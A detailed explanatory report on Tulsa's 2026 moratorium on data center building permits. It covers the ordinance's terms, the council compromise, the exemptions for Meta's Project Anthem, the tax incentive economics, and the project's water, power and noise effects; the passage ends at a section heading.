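The title of the 365-day draft is the best public guide to what the moratorium legally covers. *Oklahoma Moratoria* (2026), an inventory of such measures across the state, reports that the signed and numbered final version could not be retrieved from the city's website.

According to the City of Tulsa (2026) agenda item, the draft covered "the acceptance of applications for, processing of and issuance of building permits" for data centers in the city. The ban on accepting applications meant a company could not file early to hold a place in line. The ban on processing and issuing permits appears to go further, because it would also have stopped applications the city had received but not yet decided.

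The title refers to the "use of" property as well as construction, so the measure could have applied to a company converting an existing building into a data center, if the conversion needed a building permit. Pawhuska, Oklahoma, adopted its own pause in April after a proposal to convert an abandoned warehouse near an elementary school into an AI data center, according to *Oklahoma Moratoria*.

Some news reports described the freeze less precisely. KJRH called the draft a moratorium on "agreements" to build data centers, but companies could still have agreed to buy land, contracted for electricity or negotiated a tax incentive. The Tulsa Flyer wrote that the council had voted to pause building, though companies that already had permits could keep building. Bellis was closer to the ordinance's wording when she told The Frontier that "no new permits can be pulled for data centers".

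The Flyer also described the proposal as a moratorium on hyperscale data centers, but neither the ordinance's title nor the zoning code's definition, which Miller quoted in her February memo, sets a minimum size. Unless the body of the ordinance set a threshold, the city had to refuse permits for small server buildings as well as campuses. The council could have written a temporary threshold into the moratorium, but it would have had to choose a number before the planning office had studied the question.

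An appeal process might have helped the owner of a small data center. The ordinance's title lists one, along with "an exception", but neither the title nor the local coverage specifies who may appeal, to whom or on what grounds. Oklahoma City's appeal process is for groups that believe their projects should be exempt, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma City leaders approve data center moratorium* (2026). Tulsa's may be similar, since the two titles share much of their wording, but this is a guess.

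An owner's chance of winning an appeal depends on the missing terms. Few would succeed if they could win only by showing that the city had misapplied the ordinance, but if hardship was enough, a company that had bought light industrial land shortly before the vote would have had a decent case. If the council hears appeals itself, it can exempt projects one at a time, while an official or a board would probably have less freedom to do so.

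### The committee meeting and the vote on March 25

Opponents of data centers rallied at Dream Keepers Park the day before the vote. *Rally at Dream Keepers Park highlights concerns over data center impacts* (Rain, 2026) reported that the moratorium was meant to keep new projects from "slipping in under old rules". People at the rally still expected it to last a year. They were protesting Project Anthem, which the moratorium they were promoting would not stop.

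At a committee meeting the next afternoon, Lakin asked for 90 days, and Bellis amended her proposal to nine months after the pushback. She told the Flyer this was "a reasonable compromise". Her main concern was giving the planning office enough time to write recommendations and take them through the official process.

Bellis gave up much less than Lakin did on the length of the pause, which ended up 84 days shorter than she had drafted and 191 days longer than he had requested. But Lakin gained a provision for ending the pause early and more protection for work already planned.

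That evening, councilors spent about half an hour on two major changes to the text, according to KJRH: the new end date and an exemption for Phase 2. They then passed the moratorium unanimously. The news reports do not include a roll call, so they do not show whether all nine members were present.

The measure then went to Mayor Monroe Nichols, who had to decide whether to sign it, Ben Morgan reported. The local coverage does not record whether or when he signed it. He presumably signed it or let it stand, because the Tulsa Flyer reported in August that the moratorium was in force and had taken effect on March 25. That was also the day of the vote, so the freeze may have begun slightly later if the ordinance needed his signature first.

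### The draft and the final version

| | Draft of March 11 | Version passed on March 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 365 days | Until December 31, 2026 |
| Early end | None reported | If the council adopts new zoning rules for data centers |
| Phase 1 | Exempt | Exempt |
| Phase 2 | Could be paused | Exempt |
| Planning office reports | None reported | About every 60 days |

The period from March 25 to December 31 is 281 days. KJRH and Lakin both put the moratorium's length at about 270 days, or nine 30-day months. The headline on Ben Morgan's article said the moratorium was "for a year", but the article gave the correct end date.

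Under the final version, the freeze ends when the council adopts the new rules. If that hasn't happened by December 31, the freeze ends then unless councilors vote to extend it. The compromise gave Bellis most of the time she wanted and kept the automatic expiration in Lakin's 90-day version.

If the planning office misses the deadline and the council does not act, the 2024 rules apply again. The early-end provision could also lift the moratorium too soon if the council changes the code in stages. In August, Bellis told the Flyer that sorting data centers by square footage was a good start, but that the city also had to consider water and electricity. If the council adopted the size categories first, the moratorium might end before the city had dealt with the rest, depending on how the ordinance defines the zoning changes that end the pause. The council could avoid this by adopting all the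 changes together or by giving the first ones a later effective date.

The 60-day reports were supposed to keep the council informed while the planning office worked. On a strict schedule, they would have been due around May 24, July 23, September 21 and November 20. By August 24 the office had produced only one, and the Flyer had to file an open records request to get it. The office planned further reports for August and October and final recommendations for November, which left the planning commission and the council only a few weeks to act before December 31.

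The schedule therefore probably gave councilors less oversight than they had expected. Reports were due only "about" every 60 days, so one late report is a minor lapse. But councilors who had agreed to nine months instead of three had reason to want regular evidence that the work was on track.

### What the exemptions gave Project Anthem

Phase 1 needed an exemption even though construction had begun, because a company building such a large project is likely to apply for permits in stages. Without the exemption, the city could have let existing work continue but refused a permit for the next building. The draft included the exemption, and no councilor is reported to have objected.

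The Phase 2 exemption had much less practical effect because the land still needed rezoning. Bellis said after the vote that Phase 2 depended on "future approvals".

Without the exemption, the planning commission could still have held its April 1 hearing and the council could still have approved the rezoning, because the moratorium covered building permits, not rezoning. The developer would have had to wait until January 2027 at the latest for its first building permit, unless the council extended the freeze, but it would have needed some of that time to design the buildings anyway. The exemption probably saved a few months at most, and only if the developer won the rezoning.

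The exemption may still have had some political value. If the council had exempted only Phase 1, the developer could have taken this as a sign of how the rezoning vote would go. By exempting both phases, councilors avoided appearing to decide the case before the hearing. Oklahoma City did much the same for two pending rezoning cases.

Whether Phase 2 is still exempt from the moratorium may depend on the ordinance's exact wording. KJRH described the exemption as covering Phase 2, but *Oklahoma Moratoria* lists "one pending Phase 2 zoning case". If the ordinance exempts only that case, the developer may have lost the exemption by withdrawing the rezoning request, and a new request for the same 375 acres might not be exempt. If the ordinance exempts the project or the land, the exemption may still apply. This has not been publicly tested, and the council could clarify the exemption if it extends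 the moratorium.

### Project Clydesdale and the city limits

The moratorium applied only inside Tulsa, so it did not cover Project Clydesdale. That data center's site is on unincorporated land near Owasso, although the Flyer described the project as under construction "in north Tulsa". The Tulsa County commissioners had voted 3–0 to rezone the site from agricultural to light industrial, according to Public Radio Tulsa.

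The commissioners voted after a meeting of more than three hours, at which most speakers opposed the project. Some union members supported it because it would bring five years of construction work. Tulsa's councilors had no vote on the rezoning, and Project Clydesdale did not need a city building permit.

The city was still involved because Beale Infrastructure, the developer, planned to use mostly city water. A representative told the meeting that the data center would not share a water source with its neighbors, who get water from a rural water district. A project can therefore use Tulsa's water without going through Tulsa's zoning process. The city might have some influence as the supplier, but a freeze on building permits does not use that influence.

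This seriously limits what the moratorium could achieve. A company could look for land just outside the city, where the county decides zoning, and might still connect to city water. People living near the site would face the same noise as they would inside the city. Bellis seems to have recognized the problem. In August she said she wanted to know the community's capacity for data centers "not just within municipal boundaries, but regionally".

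### How Oklahoma City's moratorium differs

Oklahoma City's council adopted its moratorium on April 21, less than four weeks after Tulsa's. Like Tulsa's, it passed unanimously and was to end on December 31, or earlier if the council changed the zoning code. According to Freeman's memo, the city manager recommended introducing and adopting the ordinance at the same meeting. That gave companies less time to file than the two weeks between Tulsa's first reading and its vote.

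The larger difference is in scope. Oklahoma City's ordinance covers rezoning requests as well as permits, and names the expansion of data centers as well as their construction. The title of Tulsa's draft mentions neither rezoning nor expansion, although the freeze would probably have covered any expansion that needed a building permit.

Suppose a company had an option to buy farmland in May 2026. In Tulsa, it could have requested light industrial zoning, gone through the planning commission and the council during the moratorium, and been ready to apply for a building permit when the freeze ended. In Oklahoma City, it could not have started rezoning without an exemption. The Tulsa company would have been months ahead of one that had to wait, though it risked the council refusing the request or later barring large data centers from light industrial land.

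Tulsa's narrower freeze makes sense given its zoning code. The council could vote against rezoning farmland, but it had no such vote on projects on light industrial land. The permit freeze blocked projects there, where councilors had the least control.

Oklahoma City had a different problem because its code, Freeman wrote, had no category or specific rules for data centers. The city had handled its few existing ones as planned unit developments, a type of zoning written for a particular site, according to Oklahoma City Free Press' *City Council puts hold on data centers to study electricity, water use*. New projects were likely to come as rezoning requests, so the moratorium had to cover those requests.

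Tulsa could still have included rezoning. The planning commission and the council would then not have had to judge large projects under rules they already thought inadequate, and residents would not have had to attend hearings on them. But a landowner with a good proposal would have lost the chance to make a case. Other cities have included rezoning. The City of Edmond's *An Ordinance Declaring a Moratorium Until December 31, 2026* (2026) covers rezoning requests and building permits, and the City of Norman's *Ordinance Declaring a Moratorium Until June 9, 2027* covers those as well as administrative requests and approvals. Both ordinances provide for appeals.

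A broader moratorium can also have more exceptions. Oklahoma City exempted two pending rezoning cases at the start, according to the city's *Oklahoma City Council approves moratorium on new data centers* (2026). It later amended the ordinance to exempt two expansion projects by name, as Oklahoma City Free Press' *City Council’s data center exemptions raise questions of favoritism* reported. These were a Scale Datacenters facility that serves the AI company Cerebras and the 7725 Connect development, which houses the Rack59 data center. It was not immediately clear why the city chose those two.

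Tulsa exempted only the two phases of Project Anthem, the project that had prompted most of the public concern. Whether the council favored Meta depends partly on timing. Before the vote, Phase 1 was already under construction and the Phase 2 request was pending, so the council could justify both exemptions without considering who owned the project. An exemption for a company that applied after the freeze began would be harder to defend.

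### Why the vote was unanimous

Lakin told The Frontier that the final version was "the result of compromises, and that's why it passed unanimously", which is probably most of the explanation. Bellis got a freeze long enough for the planning office to do at least part of its work, and Lakin got an earlier end date and protection for projects already in progress. The final version also fit Bengel's support for Project Anthem and Decter Wright's hope for a pause of less than a year.

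Dutton's vote is harder to explain this way, because she wanted an indefinite moratorium and no data centers in the city. The council was not offering that, and if the nine-month version had failed, companies could have continued to build by right under the 2024 code. For her purposes, a freeze that exempted both phases of Project Anthem was still better than no freeze.

Councilors also had relatively little to lose by voting yes. There is no sign that the moratorium stopped any pending application, and Tulsa's largest project could continue. All 19 people who spoke about the moratorium that evening supported it. A councilor who voted no would have had to explain to them why the city should keep accepting applications under rules that the whole council had already agreed to review.

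Councilors could also vote for the pause without agreeing on what the new rules should be. Lakin could expect a code that welcomed data centers in suitable places, while Dutton could hope for one that kept them out of her district. The rules themselves would be harder to pass unanimously, because the council would have to choose how far a large data center must be from homes and which industrial land it may use.

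## What the city gains in taxes and jobs

The unanimous vote left open whether data centers benefit the city financially. Project Anthem's backers say it brings Tulsa money and jobs. Dutton doubted that data centers are "revenue generators for the city as a whole", according to the Tulsa Flyer. The City of Tulsa file includes an article on Georgia's tax breaks, which shows that her colleagues were presented with the question too.

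### The incentive district

In an incentive district, local governments exempt a project from part of its property tax for a set number of years. Project Anthem's deal exempts Meta from 85 percent of that tax for 25 years, starting when the city activates the district. Oklahoma Statutes' *Incentives or exemptions from local taxation* (2023) caps these exemptions at five years for most businesses but allows 25 for the industry category that covers data centers.

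The law limits the exemption to new investment, so local governments keep the property tax they were already collecting on the land. Bryan reported in 2024 that the site was taxed at the agricultural level, so that amount was very small.

Six bodies share the remaining 15 percent: the City of Tulsa, Wagoner County, the county health department, Catoosa Public Schools, Tulsa Tech and the Rolling Hills fire district. Each had to agree to the exemption. Press accounts of PartnerTulsa's project plan name the recipients but not their shares. In KJRH's *Project Anthem* (2024), Sharon Hale, who lived near the site, wished for more long-term jobs but thought the project would be "good for the school system". Catoosa's schools do get a share, as she expected. Tulsa Public Schools does not, so Dutton's point about "the city as a whole" is a reasonable one for families in that district.

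The tax exemption covers servers as well as land and buildings. Oklahoma taxes business equipment, and in a data center the equipment can be worth far more than the building. Oklahoma State University Extension gives the example of a $100 million building with $400 million of servers inside. Tulsa City Council described the exemption as applying to "new real and personal property investments", and personal property includes servers. Meta will therefore pay 15 percent of the normal tax on them. The Oklahoma Department of Commerce's leaflet *Oklahoma Data Center Industry Tax Incentives* says data centers cannot get a property tax exemption on servers. It may be describing a different program, and the council's account of its own agreement is the better guide.

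### What 15 percent is worth

City planning documents estimated in 2024 that the 15 percent would raise $36 million over 25 years. The other figures in this table are calculations based on that estimate and do not come from the project plan.

| | Over 25 years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full property tax | $240 million | $9.6 million |
| Collected (15%) | $36 million | $1.44 million |
| Forgone (85%) | $204 million | $8.16 million |

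The mayor's proposed city budget for 2024–25 was $1.023 billion. Even if the city kept the whole $1.44 million, the money would add only about 0.14% to a budget of that size.

The forgone tax is about $2 million per permanent job if the data center employs 100 people, and about $4 million if it employs 50. Spread over 25 years, the lower figure is roughly $82,000 per job per year, more than the average salary the backers have promised.

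KJRH's *Money for Meta* reported in April 2026 that, under the 25-year agreement, Meta will pay the city $62.5 million in lieu of taxes, to be spent on infrastructure in the area. If that is right, and the money comes on top of the $36 million, local governments would collect $98.5 million and forgo $141.5 million. The forgone tax per job would fall to about $1.4 million with 100 jobs, or $2.8 million with 50.

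Only KJRH reported this payment, which is odd for such a large sum. Bryan, Maranon and the Tulsa Flyer all gave the $36 million but did not mention the payment. When KJRH asked Bellis whether Meta would pay over time, she said "It's unclear." The payment would go to the city, while the schools and the county would still get only their shares of the 15 percent. In nearby Claremore, by contrast, Beale Infrastructure promised $180 million in lieu of taxes over 25 years, and KJRH's *$100 million to a school district* reported that most of it would go to Sequoyah Public Schools.

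The $36 million estimate may also be out of date. It has not changed since April 2024, although the announced investment has grown by at least a quarter. If the tax grew in proportion, local governments would collect about $45 million and forgo $255 million. It is also unclear how much server equipment the estimate included, or how it allowed for servers losing value and Meta replacing them. A higher equipment value would raise both the tax collected and the tax forgone.

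### Whether Meta would have come anyway

The $204 million doesn't measure what the incentive cost Tulsa, partly because it adds up 25 years of payments without discounting the later ones. If the payments are the same every year and are discounted at 5 percent a year, the tax collected is worth about $20 million today and the tax forgone about $115 million.

Tulsa gave up the $204 million in tax only if Meta would have built there without the incentive. If Meta would have gone elsewhere, nearly all of the $36 million is a gain.

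Judged on property tax alone, this incentive was better than none only if the chance of Meta coming anyway was below 15 percent. Local governments could expect $36 million with the incentive. Without it, they would get $240 million if Meta still came and almost nothing if it did not. Counting the reported $62.5 million as well raises the threshold to about 41 percent.

City staff had warned that the company would "likely" build elsewhere. If "likely" meant a two-in-three chance, the city still had a one-in-three chance of getting the data center at full tax. At those odds, the deal makes sense with the extra $62.5 million payment and looks poor without it. The case for the incentive therefore depends more on that unexplained payment than on the widely quoted $36 million.

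Little public evidence shows how likely Meta was to build in Tulsa without the tax exemption. Stitt's emphasis on energy in Rhett Morgan's article suggests that tax was not the only attraction, but other places with cheap power could have offered tax breaks too. The council could also have offered a smaller exemption, though nobody outside the negotiations knows whether Meta would have accepted it.

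Without the data center, the land might have attracted another taxpayer. A factory might receive a full exemption for the five years the law allows and then pay full taxes for 20. At the tax rate implied by the city's estimate, a factory worth about $150 million would pay the same $36 million over those 25 years as the data center, with less than a fifth of the investment. That comparison favors holding the land for a factory, but Fair Oaks had already gone two decades without an anchor tenant, and it still has room for a manufacturer next door. Water and electrical capacity may be scarcer there than land, and Oklahoma State University Extension warns that a data center can deter other industries by using them up.

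Meta is supposed to pay the full tax after 25 years, which would be about 2053 if the city activates the district when the center opens in 2028. The buildings will be old by then, and the tax will depend heavily on whether Meta still fills them with new equipment.

### Fifty jobs or a hundred

The official figures for investment and jobs have changed since the council approved the incentive.

| | 2024 | April 2026 |
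|---|---|---|
| Investment | At least $800 million | More than $1 billion |
| Permanent jobs | About 50 | About 100 |
| Construction jobs | Possibly 1,000 | More than 1,000 at the peak |

The investment figures are compatible, because $800 million was the minimum the company had to spend. The figures for permanent jobs are harder to reconcile. The estimate was about 50 in March 2026, according to Maranon, and rose to 100 the next month, when Meta announced its role publicly. Spencer Mitchell's earlier estimate covered people the company would "directly employ", in Bryan's words, while the later figure was for "operational jobs". The second figure may include contractors such as guards and maintenance workers, or Meta may be planning a larger staff. The Oklahoma Department of Commerce's *New and Expanding Oklahoma Companies* (2026) also gives a figure of 100, but it draws on public announcements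 and states that the department may not have verified them.

The average salary was $63,000 in the 2024 figures and about $65,000 in Maranon's report. Fifty jobs at $63,000 would pay a total of $3.15 million a year, and 100 jobs at $65,000 would pay about $6.5 million. Both totals are more than the $1.44 million in property tax, so wages could be the larger local benefit. But some of these workers would otherwise have had other jobs in Tulsa, and the pay from those jobs has to be subtracted from the gain.

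Other projects on the state's list create far more jobs per dollar. McKesson, a drug distributor, is spending $179 million on a warehouse in Moore and expects 633 jobs there by 2029, about 35 times as many per dollar as Project Anthem. Quantum Space, which builds spacecraft, plans at least 50 jobs in a Tulsa factory of at least 25,000 square feet, about an eightieth of Meta's floor space. Job numbers matter less if a city mainly wants tax revenue, since a project with few workers also adds little traffic or housing demand. But because 85 percent of the tax won't be collected, the case for Project Anthem depends more on jobs.

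The 1,000 construction jobs are a peak, with fewer workers at the start and end of the project. Oklahoma State University Extension notes that specialized contractors from out of town often fill such jobs. It cites research on Texas by Hicks and colleagues, who found that data centers brought a small, temporary rise in construction employment and little lasting demand for labor. They also found no effect on employment in information or computer systems design, which gives little support to the hope that a data center will attract a technology cluster.

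Construction also brings in sales tax on building materials and on what workers spend in hotels and restaurants. In Richland Parish, Louisiana, sales tax linked to another Meta data center helped pay for teacher bonuses of up to $50,000. Tulsa can expect less sales tax from the servers. Oklahoma exempts data center equipment from sales tax if the company makes at least 80 percent of its revenue from out-of-state customers, and Meta very probably does.

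### From $800 million to $3.3 billion

PartnerTulsa estimates in its project plan that three years of construction will generate $3.3 billion in economic activity, the Tulsa Flyer reported. The estimate is based on $800 million in construction costs, which works out to about $4.10 of activity for every dollar spent on building.

Such estimates use a multiplier. Economists start with the project's own spending, add the sales of its suppliers and their suppliers, and then add what all the workers spend from their wages. Suppose Meta pays a contractor $100, the contractor pays $60 of it to a concrete company, and the concrete company pays $30 of that for cement. The total "activity" is $190, which is a sum of sales and is much larger than anyone's income.

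A multiplier of 4.1 looks high. *Economic and Labor Market Impacts Analysis of a Proposed Data Center Development*, which covers the area around Columbus, Georgia, estimates that $260 million of construction a year would produce $368.1 million in output, a multiplier of about 1.4. At that rate, Tulsa's $800 million would produce about $1.1 billion. The Columbus analysis also estimates that construction would add $163.9 million a year to regional GDP, a measure that avoids counting the same dollar twice. The equivalent for Tulsa would be about $500 million. This is less than the construction costs because much of the money leaves the region to pay for materials and equipment made elsewhere.

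The gap is too wide to accept PartnerTulsa's $3.3 billion figure without seeing its method, even though Tulsa differs from Columbus and PartnerTulsa may have measured a wider area or counted more than construction. When the council considered the incentive in 2024, it published a much lower figure of "up to $50 million in direct and indirect economic activity". That might be a yearly figure for the finished center, but if both figures cover the whole project, one of them is badly wrong.

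Multipliers of this kind usually do not subtract forgone tax revenue, losses to other projects whose workers leave for the construction site, or the value of other uses for the land and power.

### Which gains are binding

Meta's remaining promises differ in how firmly they bind the company.

| Gain | Reported size | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Roads, sewers and water lines | $25 million | A requirement of the deal |
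| Payment in lieu of taxes | $62.5 million | Reportedly part of the incentive agreement |
| Franchise fees on electricity | No published estimate | Depends on how much power the center uses |
| Permanent jobs | 50 to 100 | A forecast, with no reported minimum |
| Community grants | $3 million | A company pledge |
| Training program | More than 200 graduates a year | An announced partnership |

The infrastructure is the most secure gain because it may already exist. KJRH's *Councilor critical, mayor silent on Meta's Tulsa AI data center announcement* reported in April 2026 that a company called Timber Wolf had announced the work was complete. The project needed most of the infrastructure anyway, so the wider value depends on how many other businesses use it.

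Franchise fees deserve more attention than they have received. Lakin told The Frontier that they could be "meaningful for the city". The tax agreement does not exempt Meta from them, and the city does not have to share them with the county or the schools. They may be the best answer to Dutton, but without an estimate of the center's power use and the fee rate, nobody can tell whether they will exceed the property tax.

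The grants are small compared with the property tax exemption, which saves Meta $8.16 million a year, or $3 million in less than five months. Oklahoma State University Extension advises communities to treat voluntary gifts as a supplement, because they are usually not part of the contract. Even so, when KJRH asked PartnerTulsa's Michelle Barnett about the deal after Meta's announcement, she pointed to the grants.

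Yearly reports required by state law will eventually provide better evidence on the tax. Once an incentive district has operated for nine months, the local government must send the Commerce Department a report that includes the fair market value of the exempt property, and anyone can request a copy. Tulsa's fiscal year ends on June 30, so its reports will be due by late September. They don't have to include the number of people Meta employs unless jobs are a condition of the exemption.

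## Water, electricity and noise

To estimate its franchise fees, Tulsa would need a figure for Project Anthem's power use. That figure would also help the city judge the project's physical effects. Nearly all the electricity that a data center's computers use turns into heat. Removing that heat takes water, more electricity, noisy fans or some mix of them, so a design that saves water tends to use more electricity or make more noise.

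Neither Meta nor the state gave the site's electrical load or water demand when they announced the project. The Frontier reported that companies planning data centers in Oklahoma keep such numbers private because the figures could reveal the scale of an operation or a business strategy. Tulsans therefore have few figures they can use to check Meta's several environmental pledges.

### How cooling uses water

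In evaporative cooling, warm water from the building passes through towers where part of it evaporates and carries heat away. The method is cheap and uses relatively little power, but the operator has to keep replacing the water. According to the Cherokee Nation's *Report on the Impact of Data Centers on the Economy* (2026), about 80 percent of the water evaporates and the rest generally goes to wastewater treatment.

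A closed-loop system recirculates the same liquid past the computers, but it still has to release the heat to the outside air. It can do this with radiators and fans, which need no water, or with a second stage that evaporates water. Some designs use fans in cool weather and evaporation on hot days.

Meta (2026) plans a closed-loop, liquid-cooled system in Tulsa that "will use zero water for a majority of the year", which could mean as few as 183 days. The statement sets no limit on how much water the center may use during the rest of the year. The center will presumably evaporate water on those days, which are likely to be the hottest, when Tulsans are also watering their lawns.

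Local coverage does not give the project's expected daily water demand. Councilors may have seen a figure, because the City of Tulsa's moratorium file contains an updated fact sheet on the project. The city's water utility would also need the peak demand to plan its supply. WaterWorld's *Meta to invest over $1 billion in Tulsa data center* lists the Tulsa Metropolitan Utility Authority among Meta's local partners.

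The usual benchmark is an International Energy Agency estimate that a 100-megawatt data center consumes about 530,000 gallons of water a day. The Kansas Department of Commerce's *DC Mythbuster* (2026) applies this figure to evaporative cooling and estimates that closed-loop systems save up to 70 percent, while the Cherokee Nation estimates 50 to 70 percent. The table applies those percentages to the benchmark and compares the results with the 50 million gallons a year that Meta hopes to save on farms.

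| Cooling for 100 megawatts | Gallons a day | Gallons a year | Share matched by farm savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative | 530,000 | 193 million | 26% |
| Closed loop, saving 50% | 265,000 | 97 million | 52% |
| Closed loop, saving 70% | 159,000 | 58 million | 86% |
| Air only | 0 | 0 | Nothing to match |

Project Anthem's water use could be lower than the figure in the 70 percent row if the data center evaporates water on only a few weeks' worth of days, or much higher if its load is several hundred megawatts.

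Headlines about Tulsa data centers using millions of gallons of water a day prompted a state representative to lead a legislative study in October 2025, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Clinton studies impact of data center expansion on Oklahoma’s water resources* (2025). At the benchmark rate, a center would need nearly 190 megawatts of evaporative cooling to use one million gallons a day. A large campus could use that much, but a closed-loop design would make it less likely.

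Critics said Project Atlas in Coweta would use up to 5.4 million gallons of water a day. Beale Infrastructure then announced that it would cool the site with air, and The Frontier counted at least four proposed Oklahoma data centers with similar plans. The Cherokee Nation's task force considered air cooling "not particularly viable" for large facilities because it transfers heat less efficiently and uses more power. Beale abandoned Atlas before its air cooling could be tested in an Oklahoma summer.

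Meta could also change its design. Oklahoma State University Extension advises communities to ask whether a later expansion could switch to a cooling system that uses more water, and how the operator will keep the computers cool in extreme heat. Meta answered neither question in its announcement. A new state law, Senate Bill 259, requires data centers that cool with groundwater to use closed-loop systems or something similarly water-efficient. It would not apply to a center that uses city water from lakes.

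### The pledge to return the water

Meta aims to be "water positive" in 2030, which means restoring more water to local watersheds than it consumes. The Tulsa Flyer described the goal as returning as much water as the company uses. Cheyenna Morgan called this "a lie" that technology companies came up with to make it seem that they benefit the places they occupy.

A company can count as water positive while its data center adds to the strain on a city's water supply, and the Tulsa project is a good example. There is no evidence that Meta is lying about its plans.

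Meta is working with Phytech, whose crop sensors let farmers irrigate only when plants need water. The ten-year project covers about 1,500 acres of corn, soybeans and winter wheat in the Tulsa area. It is expected to save more than 50 million gallons a year, or about 137,000 gallons a day. That equals a little over an inch of water across the fields each year, a believable saving from better-timed irrigation.

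When a farmer pumps less from a well or stream, the saved water stays there, while Tulsa treats water from its own lakes. The savings help the city only if the two sources are connected, and Meta has not identified the farms or their water supply. Even if the sources were connected, the savings would not relieve a treatment plant already running at full capacity.

The timing of water use also matters. If the data center used 500,000 gallons a day on the 100 hottest days of the year and none on the rest, it would use 50 million gallons a year, which the farm savings would exactly offset. The city would still have to deliver 500,000 gallons on each of those hot days.

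The savings also depend on an estimate of how much water farmers would have used without the sensors, which nobody can observe directly. Some farmers might use the water they save to irrigate more land. The sensor project lasts ten years, while the data center may operate for several decades.

Meta has separately promised to pay the full cost of its water and wastewater service and to set up a fund for residents who struggle with water bills or need their service lines repaired. These financial promises would matter less in a drought, when the city might have to decide who gets the water. Oklahoma's 2025 water plan, which the Cherokee Nation cites, projects that statewide water demand will grow 13 percent by 2075 and that more than half of the state's 82 planning areas will face surface water shortages.

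### How much power the site will use

A data center drawing a steady 100 megawatts would use 876 gigawatt-hours a year. The Cherokee Nation says half that amount would supply 22,400 Tulsa homes, so the full amount would supply about 44,800.

The real load could be much higher. Across 2 million square feet, 100 megawatts is 50 watts per square foot, which is modest for a building full of AI servers. Dobberstein reported that Project Atlas, which would have had the same utility as Project Anthem, Public Service Company of Oklahoma (PSO), could have supported up to 400 megawatts. At 400 megawatts, Project Anthem would use about 3,500 gigawatt-hours a year.

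### How a data center can raise other people's bills

A utility recovers the cost of power plants, substations and lines from its customers over many years, and a state regulator decides how to divide the cost among them. If the regulator spreads the cost of equipment built for a data center across all customers, households pay part of it.

Other customers can also end up paying if the data center closes early. Suppose a utility spends $300 million to serve one customer and plans to recover the money evenly over 30 years. If the customer leaves after ten years, the utility still has $200 million to recover. That is $400 for each of 500,000 remaining customers, before interest.

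Demand from data centers can also push up the wholesale price of power, which raises costs even for customers of utilities that built nothing to serve data centers. In the mid-Atlantic states, an independent market monitor attributed nearly 70 percent of recent wholesale cost increases, about $9.3 billion, to data centers. The Cherokee Nation cites this estimate but cautions that it may not apply to Oklahoma's grid. However, a large customer that pays more than it costs to serve can help cover a utility's fixed costs and hold down other customers' bills.

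Meta says it will pay the full cost of the energy the center uses, including hundreds of millions of dollars for grid infrastructure through its utility bills. Gary Demasi of Meta told The Oklahoma Eagle, in a story the Tulsa Flyer ran, that the company pays for the necessary improvements "100%". He said it was important that Meta's arrival in the community not raise anyone else's rates.

The promise is most convincing for equipment built specifically for the site. If wholesale prices rose, no bill would show the increase as a cost of Project Anthem, so Meta could pay everything PSO charged it and other customers could still pay more. Meta will pay for the infrastructure through its bills, so other customers' protection also depends on what happens if Meta uses less power than planned or leaves. Neither Meta nor the Oklahoma Department of Commerce described a minimum payment or an exit fee.

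PSO's customers faced a possible rate increase regardless of Meta. In January 2026 the utility asked the Oklahoma Corporation Commission, the state regulator, for an increase that would add about 15 percent, or $25 a month, to a typical bill. The request was still pending when the Cherokee Nation's task force finished its report. The task force could not determine how much of the increase was due to data centers, since utilities also face inflation and have to replace old equipment.

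### House Bill 2992

In March 2026, House Bill 2992 was waiting for a vote in the state House. Brad Boles, who chairs the House energy oversight committee, backed it as a way to keep data center costs off household bills. Both chambers passed it unanimously, Governor Stitt signed it on May 11, and it took effect on July 1.

The law applies to new customers that add at least 75 megawatts of demand. Utilities must charge these customers separate rates and sign long-term agreements covering the infrastructure built to serve them. Unlike a voluntary promise, these agreements can require payment even if a data center closes or uses less power than expected.

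When the task force reported in June, the Corporation Commission had not yet written the rules or approved the rates. If the rules set a low minimum payment or a short contract, households could still bear some of the risk.

It is also uncertain whether the law covers Project Anthem. The project's load is unpublished, and 100 megawatts would exceed the law's threshold while 70 would not. Meta had also planned its supply with PSO years in advance, so whether it counts as a new customer could depend on how the law treats earlier agreements.

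The law addresses complaints about secrecy by requiring developers to notify nearby landowners and local officials within 60 days of buying land for a large project. Developers who don't comply face a penalty of $1,500 a day. A year of penalties would total about $550,000, which some companies might be willing to pay to keep a $1 billion project quiet.

### What 1,500 megawatts of clean energy guarantees

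Meta has promised to match all of the center's electricity use with clean energy, and says it is adding more than 1,500 megawatts to Oklahoma's grid. That figure covers projects under contract across the state, according to the Oklahoma Department of Commerce.

The number is the projects' maximum output. If they were wind farms averaging 35 percent of that maximum, they would generate about 4,600 gigawatt-hours a year. That would match a steady load of about 525 megawatts, or about five times the use of a 100-megawatt data center. The pledge therefore looks achievable on an annual basis, provided Meta does not count the same energy toward its other data centers.

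Matching over a year is much easier than matching hour by hour, which Meta has not promised. On a still August night, the center would run on whatever plants were operating, including gas plants. The contracts do not guarantee that the grid will have enough power then, or enough lines to carry it to east Tulsa. If the projects would not have gone ahead without Meta, the contracts probably reduce how much gas Oklahoma burns over the year.

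The possible reduction is large. Generating 876 gigawatt-hours would produce about 764 million pounds of carbon dioxide at the average emission rate the Cherokee Nation uses for Oklahoma's grid.

Clean energy could also save more water than the farm project. Power plants consume water for cooling, and a federal laboratory estimates a national average of 1.2 gallons for each kilowatt-hour that data centers use. At that rate, power plants would consume about a billion gallons a year to supply a 100-megawatt center, more than five times what evaporative cooling would use on site. Oklahoma's average may be lower because wind turbines need almost no water. Little of this water would come from Tulsa's supply, but a closed-loop cooling system that uses more electricity may shift some water use elsewhere.

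### Fans and generators

The fans, pumps and chillers that cool a data center run day and night, making a steady noise. Backup generators add more noise during power cuts and when operators occasionally start them for maintenance.

The Cherokee Nation says this equipment could peak at 105 decibels, which it compares to a jet overhead. A decibel figure is hard to interpret without the distance at which it was measured. Outdoors, the level from a single machine falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a machine that measures 105 decibels at 3 feet would measure about 55 at 1,000 feet. Ten identical machines would measure about 65 at that distance and sound roughly twice as loud as one. Walls and barriers would reduce the level.

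Christian Bengel complained that he did not know what a proposed decibel limit meant, and his complaint was fair. A useful limit has to specify where and when to measure, and it needs enforcement. Linn Valley, Kansas, for example, treats exceeding its proposed limit as a zoning violation and could require tests after construction.

Generators cause air pollution as well as noise. Diesel models emit fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which contribute to heart and lung disease. Wagoner County, which shares in Project Anthem's property tax, averaged 9.7 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter of air in 2020, compared with 8.4 statewide. Data centers need state air permits for their backup generators, so permit applications may be the best place for neighbors to learn how many generators Meta plans to install.

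### The request to change the noise ordinance

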